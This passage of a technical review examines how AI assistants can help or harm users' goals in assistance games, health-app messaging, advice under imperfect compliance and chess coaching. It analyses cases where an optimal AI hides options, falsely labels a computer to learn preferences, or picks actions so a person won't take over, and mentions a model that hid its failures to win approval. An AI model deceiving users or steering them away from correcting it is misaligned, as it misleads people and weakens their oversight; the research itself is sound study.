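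One objection is that the model treats the person's possible preferences, and how they change, as known. Carroll and colleagues reply that this strengthens their conclusion, since the dilemma remains even with perfect knowledge. But people building an assistant lack that knowledge, which is a separate problem. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 frontier models on simulated months of conversation in which events in a user's life changed their preferences. All of them tended to pick the preference the user had since abandoned, and adding memory or retrieval tools didn't fix this. An assistant that makes this mistake would serve the old goal even if its designers had told it to serve the new one.

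The paper proposes the last objective in the table as a cautious option, but Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that inaction always satisfies it, so in practice following it would often mean doing nothing. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself, and would limit it rather than rule it out. One of their limits caps the total conflict an AI may cause between a person's short-term wants and their longer-term goals and values. Another is based on whether the person, looking back at the end, endorses what happened.

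Both limits have problems described earlier. The first allows later conflict to be discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a conflict that begins in 20 days and never ends adds up to 1.22 times one day's conflict now, less than the 1.9 times for a conflict that lasts only today and tomorrow. The second limit can't work alone, because the converted Bob would endorse his conversion. Kanwal and Tran offer their proposal as a sketch and haven't yet tested it.

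### Simulations of shrinking choice

Influence might also narrow what people do without changing any single preference very much. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that this can happen even when an AI is truthful and tries only to give people what they want. They define a person's agency as the total value of the goals open to them and illustrate the danger with simulations.

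In each one, a person chooses 10,000 times among four options that are equally good in the long run. In the first, one option pays 1 every time, another pays 4 a quarter of the time, the third pays 10 a tenth of the time, and the last pays 100 once in a hundred times. An AI watches and keeps a running estimate of each option's value. It ranks them first 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, respectively, because chance affects its estimates of the riskier options more.

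In the second, random outside influences push the value of each option up and down, and the person keeps choosing all four. The third adds an AI that recommends the option it estimates the person values most. Each recommendation raises that option's value by only 0.005 times the size of the random influences, but the person ends up choosing only one option.

A nudge this small can matter because it is consistent. Suppose outside events move an option's value up or down by 1 at random at each step. Most of these movements cancel out, and after 10,000 steps the value is typically about 100 away from where it started. Nudges of 0.005 that always favour the same option add up to 50 over the same period.

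An AI that knew only the person's starting values still narrowed their choices, but by less. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift any option's value preserved more variety, a result Mitelut and colleagues call trivial. They would prefer an AI that weighs agency separately from reward, giving less weight to any goal that an action makes less valuable. Suppose an action raises one goal from 10 to 13 and lowers another from 4 to 2. The plain total rises from 14 to 15, but if the lowered goal counts for only a quarter of its new value, the total falls to 13.5 and the AI does better not to act.

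The main objection to the simulations is that they assume the effect they are meant to demonstrate. The narrowing comes from a rule that recommending an option makes it more valuable, and the paper doesn't measure how much real recommendations raise an option's value. The AI also recommends whatever currently looks best and has no incentive to narrow anyone's choices. The loss of variety is a side effect, so the simulations don't show that reducing agency is optimal for an AI.

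It is also debatable whether the simulated person has lost anything. Their total reward is considerably higher with the AI than without it, because the option they settle on has become more valuable to them. A patient who gives up three other evening activities to focus on their exercises also chooses among fewer options, and may be doing what they set out to do.

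## Shared goals with hidden information or imperfect compliance

In the last two sections, harming the person's goal was optimal for the AI because it had a reward term or a discount factor that the person didn't share. In an assistance game, a person and an AI act in the same environment with the same reward and discount factor, but only the person knows the reward function. Even so, an optimal AI will sometimes hide information from the person or recommend something that looks like a mistake.

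### One reward function for two players

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formally defines the game with a set of states and separate sets of actions for the person and the AI. The reward is R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_A are the two players' actions, and θ represents what the person wants. Only the person observes θ, but both players know how likely each possible θ is at the start. Both receive R at every step and discount it by the same factor.

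The AI's reward depends on what the person wants, which the AI can't see, so the AI does better if it finds out and the person does better by showing it. This gives them reason to learn and teach even if the objective doesn't explicitly include either.

An AI that shares the patient's discount factor and rewards has no reason to discourage the patient.

However, the shared reward is distinct from the stated goal. The same AI has no reason to encourage the patient at s1 either, so it lets them quit. An assistance game protects the intended goal only to the extent that the shared reward favours it.

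The argument also assumes that the person knows the facts, understands the consequences of each action and chooses well. If any of these assumptions fails, the AI can improve on what the person would do alone, but the best way to do so may not look like help.

### Hiding information for the person's benefit

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) ask whether an AI that shares a person's goals would ever interfere with what the person sees, in games where each player sees only part of the situation. They count an action as interference if the AI had another action with the same effects and the same immediate reward that would have given the person a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first alone, by deleting or scrambling parts, but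 not the other way round.

The optimal AI often gives the person information instead of interfering. In one of their examples, an AI installs software on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. If the AI first turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, for an average of 0.5. The optimal AI therefore reveals its own failures, unlike the model in the booking experiment described earlier, which learned from users' approval and hid its failures.

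The result changes when the AI knows something the person doesn't. In another example, a person wants to install one of ten versions of CUDA, a package that lets programs use graphics processors. The person sees a list of the available versions, but only the AI knows which are compatible with the other software on the machine. The AI can't talk to the person, but it can remove versions from the list. The person gets a reward of 1 for installing a version that is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

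Emmons and colleagues make every combination of availability and compatibility equally likely, provided that at least one version is both. If the AI removes nothing, the person can only pick an available version and hope. This works about 53% of the time:

0.5 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) / (1 − 0.75¹⁰) ≈ 0.53

If the AI removes every incompatible version, any version still on the list will work, and the person succeeds every time. Since leaving the list alone is the only action that doesn't interfere, every optimal pair of policies requires interference. The person is also playing optimally, and doesn't need to decode the AI's action to do so, because they can pick from the list as if the AI hadn't changed it.

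Removing versions makes the list less complete, but it raises the person's chance of reaching their goal, so it isn't harmful under the definition used here.

### Why this doesn't contradict the value of information

By a classic theorem, more information never makes a lone decision-maker worse off if it's free and they use it well. They can always ignore the extra information and do what they would have done without it.

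The person with the full list of versions can't turn it into the filtered list, because only the AI knows which versions are incompatible. Removing versions 3 and 7 deletes information when considered on its own. But a person who knows that the AI removes exactly the incompatible versions can learn from the filtered list which versions are compatible, which they couldn't learn from the full list.

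Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition of interference, which applies to the AI's whole policy. A policy interferes if another policy with the same effects would give the person more information, when the person knows which policy the AI is following. They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the AI doesn't interfere in this second sense. The proof extends the argument for the lone decision-maker. If a more informative policy exists, the AI can switch to it and the person can do the scrambling themselves, so neither loses anything.

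They also prove that the AI never needs to interfere, even through single actions, when it has no private information, meaning that the person's observations already determine everything the AI sees. The same is true when the AI can send the person messages long enough to contain everything it knows. For example, an AI that could write "versions 3 and 7 won't work" would have no reason to hide those versions.

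### Two further reasons to interfere

The AI may also interfere to find out what the person wants. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers for a job, and the AI will have to choose one for a second job later. The person strongly prefers either machines built around graphics processors (GPUs) or machines built around ordinary processors (CPUs), and slightly prefers one brand of CPU. Both computers available for the first job are CPU machines. Getting the right brand is worth 1 now, and getting the right type of machine will be worth 10 later.

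If the AI describes both computers accurately, the person picks their favourite brand, which is worth 1. The AI doesn't learn whether they prefer a GPU, so it has to guess on the second job and is right half the time, which is worth 5 on average. If the AI falsely labels one computer as a GPU machine, the person's choice reveals which type they prefer. They get the right brand only half the time, which is worth 0.5 on average, but the AI is certain to get the second job right, which is worth 10. Without discounting, the total is 6 with accurate descriptions and 10.5 with the false label. The false label is better whenever the shared discount factor is above 0.1.

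Here the AI's interference lowers the person's chance of getting the brand they wanted for the first job from 1 to one half, in exchange for a better result on the second job. Another optimal solution is for the person to use the first choice as a code, picking the left-hand computer if they like GPUs. This also gives 10.5, but Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible that people would do this. Neither approach is needed if the person and the AI can communicate freely. The AI could ask the person what they prefer, but they might not find it very helpful if they had to answer a question before every decision.

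The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues use the softmax rule described earlier, under which people are more likely to choose correctly when more is at stake. In one example, a person must choose between two options for a command. The right one is equally likely to be worth 7 or 1, and the wrong one is worth 0. The AI can show them the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which only identifies the better option.

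| What the AI shows | Right choice when it is worth 7 | Right choice when it is worth 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full manual | 99.9% | 73.1% | 3.86 |
| Short summary | 98.2% | 98.2% | 3.93 |

With the summary, the person always thinks that 4 is at stake, so they take moderate care every time. On average they do slightly better than with the manual, but they get the important decision wrong about twenty times as often, which matters if the harm from a wrong choice is worse than a missed reward. The summary is better only for people above a certain level of rationality, because someone who chooses almost at random gains more from knowing when the stakes are high.

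Emmons and colleagues also simulate a choice among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1, one of which only the person sees. If the AI knows all the other numbers and the person reliably picks the best product based on what they can see, the chosen product's value averages 1.33 when the AI hides nothing. Hiding the two or three products with the lowest numbers known to the AI raises the average to 1.42. Hiding four brings it back to 1.33, because the AI is then choosing for the person and the person's knowledge goes unused.

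All these forms of interference benefit the person because the model assumes an optimal AI that shares their reward. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the AI's policy can still form accurate beliefs, only less certain ones. Real users seldom know an assistant's policy. Someone who believed the false GPU label would be deceived in the ordinary sense, and they couldn't tell a helpful filter from one that served the company.

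### When the person has the wrong model of the world

Two players can also share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-View Decision Processes*, call this the helper-AI problem. The person and the AI have the same reward function but assume different transition probabilities, and the AI's are correct. The AI commits to a policy, and the person then chooses the best response under their own mistaken model.

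In one of their examples, an AI drives a car and a person can take over. Faster lanes are riskier, but the person overestimates the risk and so prefers a slower lane than is best. The numbers in this version are invented. Taking over carries a penalty of 2, and the person always moves to the slow lane after taking over.

| The AI's lane | True value | Value according to the person | What the person does | Actual result |
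|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 | Takes over, expecting 5 − 2 = 3 | 3 |
| Middle | 8 | 4 | Leaves the AI alone | 8 |
| Slow | 5 | 5 | Leaves the AI alone | 5 |

The middle lane is the AI's best choice, even though the person would prefer the slow lane and the AI knows that the fast lane is better. The AI picks the middle lane because the person considers it just good enough that they don't take over.

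An AI that ignored the disagreement and drove in the fast lane would do worse (3) than one that adopted the person's mistaken beliefs (5). Dimitrakakis and colleagues found the same order in their simulations when the penalty for taking over was small. Policies that allowed for the person's model did considerably better than either. They also prove a limit on how much the AI can lose by wrongly assuming that the person's model is correct, but with their discount factor of 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit exceeds the largest possible total reward unless the two models are almost identical.

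Our patient could be in the same position as the driver. Suppose they believe that an exercise session moves them forward only 80% of the time, when in fact it always does. At s2, pursuing recovery seems to them to be worth −0.47, compared with 0.13 for giving up, so they abstain. The AI knows that pursuing recovery is worth 0.20. A message that gets the patient to exercise for one day therefore looks to them like a loss of 0.60 but is actually a gain of 0.07, before subtracting the message's cost. From s3 onward, they keep exercising despite their doubts.

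The patient's chance of recovery rises from 0 to 1, so the message only looks harmful. The car example is less clear. The middle lane is better than the slow one under the shared reward, which counts both speed and safety. But if the person had said only that they wanted to arrive without an accident, the middle lane would lower their chance of reaching that goal.

This argument depends on the AI's estimates being correct. If the person's estimates were correct instead, the middle lane would be worth 4 and the slow lane 5, and the AI would have chosen its driving to keep the person from stepping in to correct it. The next section covers the possibility that the AI is mistaken.

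### Advice that people follow only some of the time

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) considers an AI that can only make suggestions. Its smallest example has two decisions, which we can describe as choices about treatment. A patient first chooses between a gentle programme and an intensive one. The gentle programme is sure to bring some improvement (worth 0.5). In the intensive programme, the patient must also choose a technique. The right one brings full recovery (worth 1), and the wrong one injures them (worth −1).

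The best plan is the intensive programme with the right technique. Left alone, this patient would choose the gentle programme and get 0.5. If they ended up in the intensive programme, they would pick a technique at random.

Suppose the AI recommends the best action each time and the patient follows each recommendation with probability a. With probability 1 − a they stay in the gentle programme and get 0.5. With probability a they enter the intensive programme, where they use the right technique with probability (1 + a)/2, for an average of a. The expected result is

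**(1 − a)/2 + a²**

This is less than the 0.5 the patient would get alone whenever a is below one half.

| Chance of following advice | Result of recommending the best action | Chance of injury | Result of the best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.46 | 4.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 9.4% | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 12.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 9.4% | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |

If the patient follows advice less than half the time, the best first recommendation is the gentle programme, even though it would be wrong for someone who always listened. This patient would have chosen the gentle programme anyway, but the recommendation would matter for one who also chose the programme at random. Such a patient, following advice 30% of the time, would average 0.25 alone, 0.37 if the AI recommended the intensive programme and 0.43 if it recommended the gentle one. Under either recommendation,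 the AI also recommends the right technique to anyone who enters the intensive programme.

Whether the over-ambitious advice harms the patient's goal depends on which goal they named. If they wanted to get better, their chance of doing so falls from 1 to 0.91 when they follow a quarter of the advice. If they wanted only full recovery, their chance rises from 0 to 0.16, so the advice counts as helpful under this definition even though it lowers the average result. The gentle recommendation protects the patient from injury but gives up the chance of full recovery.

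An adherence rate near one half isn't unusual. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites the World Health Organization's observation that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness can be as low as 50%. It also cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, reducing profitability by nearly 6%.

They prove that even rare departures from the AI's advice can leave people arbitrarily worse off than if they had received no advice. We can see why by making the injury worse, with a value of −M instead of −1. Recommending the best action then does harm whenever M is greater than a/(1 − a). A patient who follows 99% of the advice is therefore better off without it if the injury is more than 99 times as bad as full recovery is good.

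Both papers account for imperfect compliance by replacing the original MDP with one in which a recommendation takes effect with probability a and the person otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This is still an ordinary MDP, so standard methods solve it. If the AI has the right model of the person, following the optimal policy for this new MDP never leaves them worse off on average than they would be alone. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also show that the results of the best advice never get worse as people become more likely to follow it. Ordinary advice lacks this property, as the first three rows of the table show.

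Dieckow and Murena tested the approach on simulated users navigating a grid. Across 20 randomly generated users, advice that accounted for each user's behavior gave better and more consistent results than advice based on the task alone, especially when users rarely listened. In another simulation, users became less willing to listen over time, and the AI saved its suggestions for the squares where they mattered most. Nobody has yet tested the method on people.

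### Chess moves for the player who has to finish the game

*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* provides evidence from real players. A chess engine recommends the best move assuming both sides play almost perfectly from then on, but a weak player may not be able to handle the resulting position. The researchers trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict the move a player of a given rating would make and that player's chance of winning from any position. Their assistant recommends the move with the best predicted result for that player, even if the move is weaker by the engine's standards.

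They first compared the two kinds of recommendation in simulation, at 100,000 positions for each of five ratings. Simulated players rated 800 (beginners) won over 2 percentage points more often after one tailored move than after one move chosen by Stockfish, a leading engine. For players rated 2400, who play closer to the engine's level, the difference was about 0.3 points.

When the assistant could intervene repeatedly, the advantage of tailored moves depended on how often it did so. Tailored moves were better for players rated 800 even when the assistant chose half of all moves, but for players rated 2400 they were better only when it chose up to about 5%. As the assistant makes more of the moves, the rest of the game resembles the player's own play less, and the engine's assumption of strong play becomes more accurate.

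The researchers then recruited 20 players from chess clubs, who played 600 games. Each game started just after a move by the engine, the tailored assistant or the model of an ordinary player, and the participant played on against a computer opponent of similar strength. Participants rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the tailored assistant's move than after either alternative. In the weakest group, the lead over the engine's move was more than 35 percentage points. The strongest players showed no difference, although the model had predicted a lead of at least 20 points for them too.

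These leads are much larger than an assistant would achieve in normal play, because the researchers used only positions where the model predicted a large advantage. Participants also could not reject a move, so the experiment tests whether a move suits the player who has to follow it up, but not whether a player would accept a recommendation that looks weak.

The goal in chess is to win, so the tailored move is harmful only when judged as a single step. It gives up some of the advantage a perfect player could have kept, but makes the actual player more likely to win.

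### What it is now possible to compute

For a long time, assistance games were mainly a theoretical tool. To play one optimally, the AI has to plan over everything it might come to believe about the person's goal, and the number of cases grows very quickly. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows the goal. This made larger problems feasible, though they were still small by practical standards. Partially observable games of the kind Emmons and colleagues study are even harder to solve.

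Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which the person's first action can reveal the goal at no loss to them. A computer can solve these games exactly and quickly. Their example also shows how a shared reward can fail to protect the goal. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The person's shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the other shape needs one at the side and one on top.

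Suppose the robot starts out giving the person's shape a probability of one quarter. The person places a block at the side. The robot reasons that someone who wanted this shape would certainly do that, while someone who wanted the other would do it half the time, and raises the probability to

(0.25 × 1) / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

This probability is still below one half, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot completes the wrong shape from the other side. Whenever the robot's initial probability is below one third, the person cannot stop it from completing the wrong shape. The robot harms the goal itself while trying to maximise the person's reward.

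The robot misinterprets the person because it treats them as if they were building alone. A robot that expects the person to take its reactions into account infers that a block at the side means the first shape, because someone who wanted the other shape would have made that clear by putting a block on top. With this interpretation, the pair builds the right shape whatever the robot believed at the start. The proof assumes an almost perfectly rational person who chooses actions partly for what the robot will infer from them.

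*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with a performance guarantee for games that a person and an AI play repeatedly. In each round, the person knows their current goal and acts, and the AI responds to that action without seeing the goal. Over time, the pair's average reward reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

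A guarantee of 63% doesn't rule out harm. If a person could get 80% of the best possible reward with an assistant that did nothing, a learning assistant could meet the guarantee and still leave them worse off. The guarantee allows the person's wants to change from round to round, but only in ways that don't depend on what the AI does, which excludes cases like Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories.

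Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, gave up exact solutions to work on a much larger problem. Their assistant helps a player build a house in the computer game *Minecraft* without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400 structures. It learns to predict the plan and the player's next actions, and uses these predictions to search for good moves. With a simulated player, it built about a quarter of the house and cut the player's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%. In a study, 16 people rated the helpfulness of the new assistant at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant at 1.7 and an expert human helper at 4.0.

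Before developing this method, Laidlaw and colleagues tried a standard learning algorithm, which hardly helped. They then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks, to give it a clearer signal. They point out that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant could earn more reward by stopping the player from placing blocks and placing them itself. With one assistant trained this way, the pair completed 62% of the house, compared with 71% for the simulated player alone. That assistant was bad at the task, and nothing suggests that it had learned to block the player.

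The performance of any assistant of this kind also depends on how accurately it models the person. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight simulated players and tested each assistant with all the other players. The assistants trained with near-perfect planners did worst, while the best were trained with players that both planned and imitated how real people build.

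## When the AI does not know whether it helps or harms

The theorem that an AI never gains by harming the person in the chainworld assumes that the AI knows how each of its messages affects that person. A new app starts without this knowledge. Some messages may have effects that nobody has measured, patients may react to the same message in opposite ways, and the app's model of a patient may be wrong. Even an AI with a sound objective can then send a message that lowers someone's chance of recovery.

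### Trying a message of unknown effect

Suppose the AI has one message for the original patient and doesn't know whether it will raise their discount factor to 0.8 or lower it to 0.4. At s1 the patient is already abstaining, so a discouraging message changes nothing there and the AI loses only the penalty of 1. If the message turns out to be encouraging, the AI gets 5.56 instead of −2.37, a gain of 7.93. Writing p for the chance that it is encouraging, one try is worthwhile when

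**p × 7.93 > (1 − p) × 1**

which means p above about 0.11. One try is enough, because the patient either works that day or doesn't.

At s2 the same experiment is a bad idea whatever p is. The patient works there without help, so the AI loses 1 by sending an encouraging message and gains nothing. If the message is discouraging, the AI loses 2.84 in total and the patient's chance of recovery falls from 1 to 0.9. So it is better to try new messages on patients who have stopped exercising than on those who are doing well.

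Trying a message at s1 can't show whether it is discouraging or just useless, since the patient abstains in both cases. This doesn't affect the AI's decision at s1, where it should stop sending the message either way. But to find out whether a message does harm, somebody has to send it to a patient who would otherwise have worked.

A single try is also less informative if even the right message works only some of the time. Suppose the AI thinks the patient is equally likely to be responsive, meaning the message works half the time, or unresponsive, meaning it never works. Another try is then worthwhile as long as the probability that the patient is responsive exceeds about 0.22. That probability falls from 0.5 to 0.33 after one failure and to 0.2 after two, so the AI gives up after the second. More than a quarter of responsive patients never recover under this policy, because they quit after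 the first failure or the AI stops trying after the second. The AI harms nobody by the definition used here, but because it does not know who is responsive, some patients miss help that would have worked.

### A message that helps some patients and puts off others

Suppose the AI looks after a group of patients who are all at s2. A share q of them have a discount factor of 0.59, which is just too low for them to work there unprompted. They need one encouraging message and then continue unaided. The others have a discount factor of 0.6 and would work anyway, but the message irritates them and they skip a day if they get it. The AI knows q but can't tell which patients need the message.

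The table gives the AI's value under three plans for each kind of patient. In the last plan, the AI stays silent for a day, sees who worked, and sends the message only to those who didn't.

| Patient | Message today | Never send it | Watch for a day first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the message | 6.29 | −2.37 | 4.64 |
| Put off by it | 4.45 | 7.29 | 7.29 |

The first figure is −1 + 0.9 × 8.1, since sending one message subtracts 1 and moves the patient to s3. Watching first is worth less for the same patient, because they have a 0.1 chance of quitting while the AI waits a day: 0.9 × (0.9 × 6.29 − 0.1 × 5) ≈ 4.64. The other figures come from earlier calculations.

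If the AI has to decide once and for all, messaging everyone gains 8.66 for each patient who needs it and loses 2.84 for each one it puts off. It is the better plan when

q × 8.66 > (1 − q) × 2.84, or q above about 0.25

If the AI can watch for a day first, messaging everyone at once gains only 1.65 for each patient who needs it, because the AI would otherwise have reached them a day later. The loss for the others is unchanged. It should message everyone at once only when

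q × 1.65 > (1 − q) × 2.84, or q above about 0.63

Suppose 30 of 100 patients need the message to recover, but the AI cannot tell which ones. If it never sends the message, 70 recover. If it messages everyone, an average of 93 recover, made up of all 30 who need the message and 63 of the other 70. The remaining seven quit because of the message, though they would have recovered without it. If the AI makes only a one-off decision, messaging everyone is still its best plan, even though its only positive reward is for recovery. A plan that harms some people can therefore be optimal under a sound objective.

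Whether to call the message harmful depends on whose chance of recovery we measure. The AI can't distinguish the patients, so it assigns each one the same chance, which the message raises from 0.70 to 0.93. But for a patient who would have worked anyway, the chance falls from 1 to 0.9. The AI knows roughly how many of these patients it will lose, but it can't know which ones.

Watching for a day first removes most of the conflict. On average, 97 of the 100 patients then recover, but waiting still harms the other three, who quit during that day without a message. The AI's value per patient is 6.50, compared with 5.01 for messaging everyone and 6.99 if it knew each patient's type. When 70 of the 100 need the message, the AI does better by messaging everyone immediately, and about three patients quit who would have recovered without the message.

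The penalty for messages also raises these thresholds. If only recoveries counted, messaging everyone would be better than permanent silence once q exceeds 0.09, and better than watching first once q exceeds one half. When q is between one of these figures and the AI's corresponding threshold, the AI holds back messages that would have led to more recoveries.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, derive the rule for recoveries alone in a different setting, where one AI model monitors another and interrupts when it expects a failure. If r is the share of failures that interruptions rescue and d the share of successes that they disrupt, interrupting raises the success rate when the original failure rate exceeds

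d / (r + d)

With r = 1 and d = 0.1, as for the patients at s2, this gives the 0.09 above. In their experiments, the monitor predicted failure well, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But its interruptions cut one model's success rate on a question-answering benchmark by about 26 percentage points, because that model rarely recovered from them and often went off track. On a simulated household task, the failure rate in a pilot of 50 attempts was 89% and the threshold was about 82%, so interrupting was expected to help a little. In the full test, it raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

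Software agents don't get irritated, so these rates are not evidence about patients. The same arithmetic applies to patients, however, and an AI can predict who is about to fail without knowing whom a message will help.

### Notifications that helped after bad weeks

Some evidence suggests that real messages can either help or harm. In *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns*, NeCamp, Sen and colleagues (2020) followed 1,565 doctors in their first year of training, a stressful period with high rates of depression. Every week for six months, an app randomly assigned each doctor to receive notifications about mood, physical activity or sleep, or to receive none. In weeks with notifications, the doctor had a 50% chance of getting one each day. Wristbands recorded steps and sleep, and the doctors rated their mood daily on their phones.

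The effect of the notifications depended on how the previous week had gone. These are the estimated effects compared with a week of silence:

| Notifications | After a bad week | After a good week |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind, effect on mood | +0.19 (previous mood 3) | −0.12 (previous mood 9) |
| Activity, effect on daily steps | +165 (previous average 5,625) | −60 (previous average 12,100) |
| Sleep, effect on nightly sleep | +8 minutes (previous average 5 hours) | −5 minutes (previous average 8 hours) |

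Because the app chose the weeks at random, the tendency of bad weeks to be followed by better ones doesn't fully explain the pattern. It resembles the contrast between s1 and s2, because the messages help people who are struggling and slightly hinder those who are doing well. NeCamp and colleagues suggest sending notifications only when the previous week's mood was below 7. The median mood was 7.33, so always sending them would have been slightly counterproductive in a typical week.

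The harmful half of the pattern is less certain. When NeCamp and colleagues allowed for a curved relationship, the effects on steps and sleep after good weeks were near zero instead of negative. The result for steps also depends on how they filled in missing data. All the effects are small, and the notifications had no visible effect on long-term mental health.

The trial also doesn't show that people come in fixed types, as they do in the group at s2. Characteristics such as gender and a history of depression predicted little about who would benefit. The same doctor could benefit one week and be worse off another. This helps an app, because last week's sleep is much easier to observe than a hidden type.

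### Planning with a simplified model of the person

An app has only tens or hundreds of interactions with each person, too few to learn by trial and error alone. Nofshin and colleagues proposed the chainworld partly to solve this problem. Their AI generates many candidate people at random, picks the one whose behaviour best fits what it has observed, and plans for that person. The candidate will never match the real person exactly, so the researchers tested in simulation how much the errors matter.

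Each experiment had 200 trials of 15 episodes, with a different simulated person in each trial. An episode is one complete attempt at the goal. The experiments compared the chain model with five alternatives, including two standard learning methods and two policies that sent the same kind of intervention at every step. When the person was a chainworld, the chain model personalised fastest and reached the performance of an AI that knew the person's true parameters. The standard method that learns without a model needed at least 100 episodes to do better than choosing at random.

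They then made the simulated people differ from the model in twelve ways, each in a mild and a severe version. The table shows the AI's average reward in the sixth episode for half of these conditions. Higher (less negative) numbers are better.

| What the model gets wrong | Mild: chain model | Mild: best alternative | Severe: chain model | Severe: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden changes from step to step | −14.5 | −14.4 | −36.0 | −33.4 |
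| Discount factor changes from step to step | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
| Chance of progress changes from step to step | −5.8 | −15.2 | −19.4 | −17.9 |
| Person chooses inconsistently | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
| Distance to quitting is wrong | −10.1 | −15.6 | −27.3 | −24.5 |
| Distance to the goal is wrong | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

The chain model led in ten of the twelve mild conditions in the published figures (nine according to the paper's text) and in seven of the severe ones. Where it trailed, most of the differences were within the margin of error. The clear exception was the condition with a severe error about distance to the goal. An app that misjudges how far a patient still has to go will send its messages at the wrong points.

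Nofshin and colleagues also conclude that modeling the burden well is particularly important, because even the AI with perfect knowledge struggled when the burden kept changing. This is partly because the disturbance was large relative to the burden. Average burdens in the simulations lay between −1 and −0.2, and the severe version moved them up or down by as much as 2.5 at each step, which sometimes made exercise pleasant. The same disturbance matters much less to a goal reward of 5 to 15. But the conclusion probably holds, because the same disturbance did less damage when applied to the penalty for losing progress and the reward for quitting, which had ranges about as narrow as the burden's.

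These experiments can't show how an AI behaves when its messages do harm. Every simulated intervention was helpful, and the AI considered only candidate people whom messages would help or not affect. If a message had discouraged someone, the closest explanations available to the AI would have been that the message did nothing or that the person behaved erratically. The AI would stop sending messages if it concluded that they did nothing, but might continue if it concluded that the person was erratic. The reported results also leave out people who wouldn't reach the goal even with the best possible help, although Nofshin and colleagues say leaving them out doesn't change which methods do better.

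A study with real users would be much stronger evidence. Nofshin described a language-learning study as in progress in 2025, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by December 2026. The publication list on Nofshin's website, as of November 2025, contains no user study of the framework.

### Assuming that people are less patient than they are

Some errors in a model are worse than others, so a designer might choose deliberately which way to be wrong. Moore and colleagues do this for discounting. Measured human discounting is closer to a hyperbolic curve than to the chainworld's constant discount factor. On a hyperbolic curve, a reward t steps away is worth

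1 / (1 + kt)

of its full value, where k is the person's degree of impatience.

With k = 1, the reward is worth 1/2 after one step, 1/3 after two, 1/4 after three and 1/5 after four, so each step of delay reduces its value by less than the one before.

Planning for a person who discounts hyperbolically takes a lot of computation, so Moore and colleagues ask which constant discount factor is the best substitute. An AI that uses the wrong factor can miss a necessary intervention because it predicts the person will reach the goal alone, or it can intervene needlessly when the person would have reached it anyway. The researchers consider a missed intervention worse because the person then fails to reach the goal, while a needless one only annoys them.

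To avoid missed interventions, the substitute must favour the nearer distraction whenever the real person does. If the distraction is ℓ steps away and the goal Δ steps further, this requires

γ^Δ ≤ (1 + k(ℓ − 1)) / (1 + k(ℓ − 1 + Δ))

The strictest case is a distraction one step away and a goal one step beyond it, which gives the safe discount factor

**γ = 1 / (1 + k)**

This applies the person's discounting at the first step, where it is steepest, to every step. The proof assumes that the results of actions are certain, that work carries no burden and that the person always picks the better option. The AI must also assume that its intervention is as strong as possible. Otherwise, it may stay silent because it expects its message to fail.

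Suppose k = 1, the goal is worth 1, and a distraction is available two steps sooner. At the first step, the person chooses the goal if the distraction is worth less than 0.33. An AI using the safe discount factor of 0.5 predicts this only if the distraction is worth less than 0.25, so it intervenes needlessly when the distraction is worth between 0.25 and 0.33. An older approximation, e^(−k), gives a discount factor of about 0.37, which widens the range of needless intervention to between 0.14 and 0.33.

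Moore and colleagues tested these choices on simulated people who discounted hyperbolically, in 1,000 random environments of 8 to 20 states, with five runs in each. The AI had to learn how each environment worked, and over 100 episodes it earned more with constant discount factors than with the hyperbolic model, even though the hyperbolic model was correct and the AI knew the people's k. The hyperbolic model predicted the people's valuations more accurately, but it missed more interventions. When the AI knew the environment in advance, the hyperbolic model did as well as an AI with perfect knowledge, so the problem came from combining it with incomplete knowledge of the environment.

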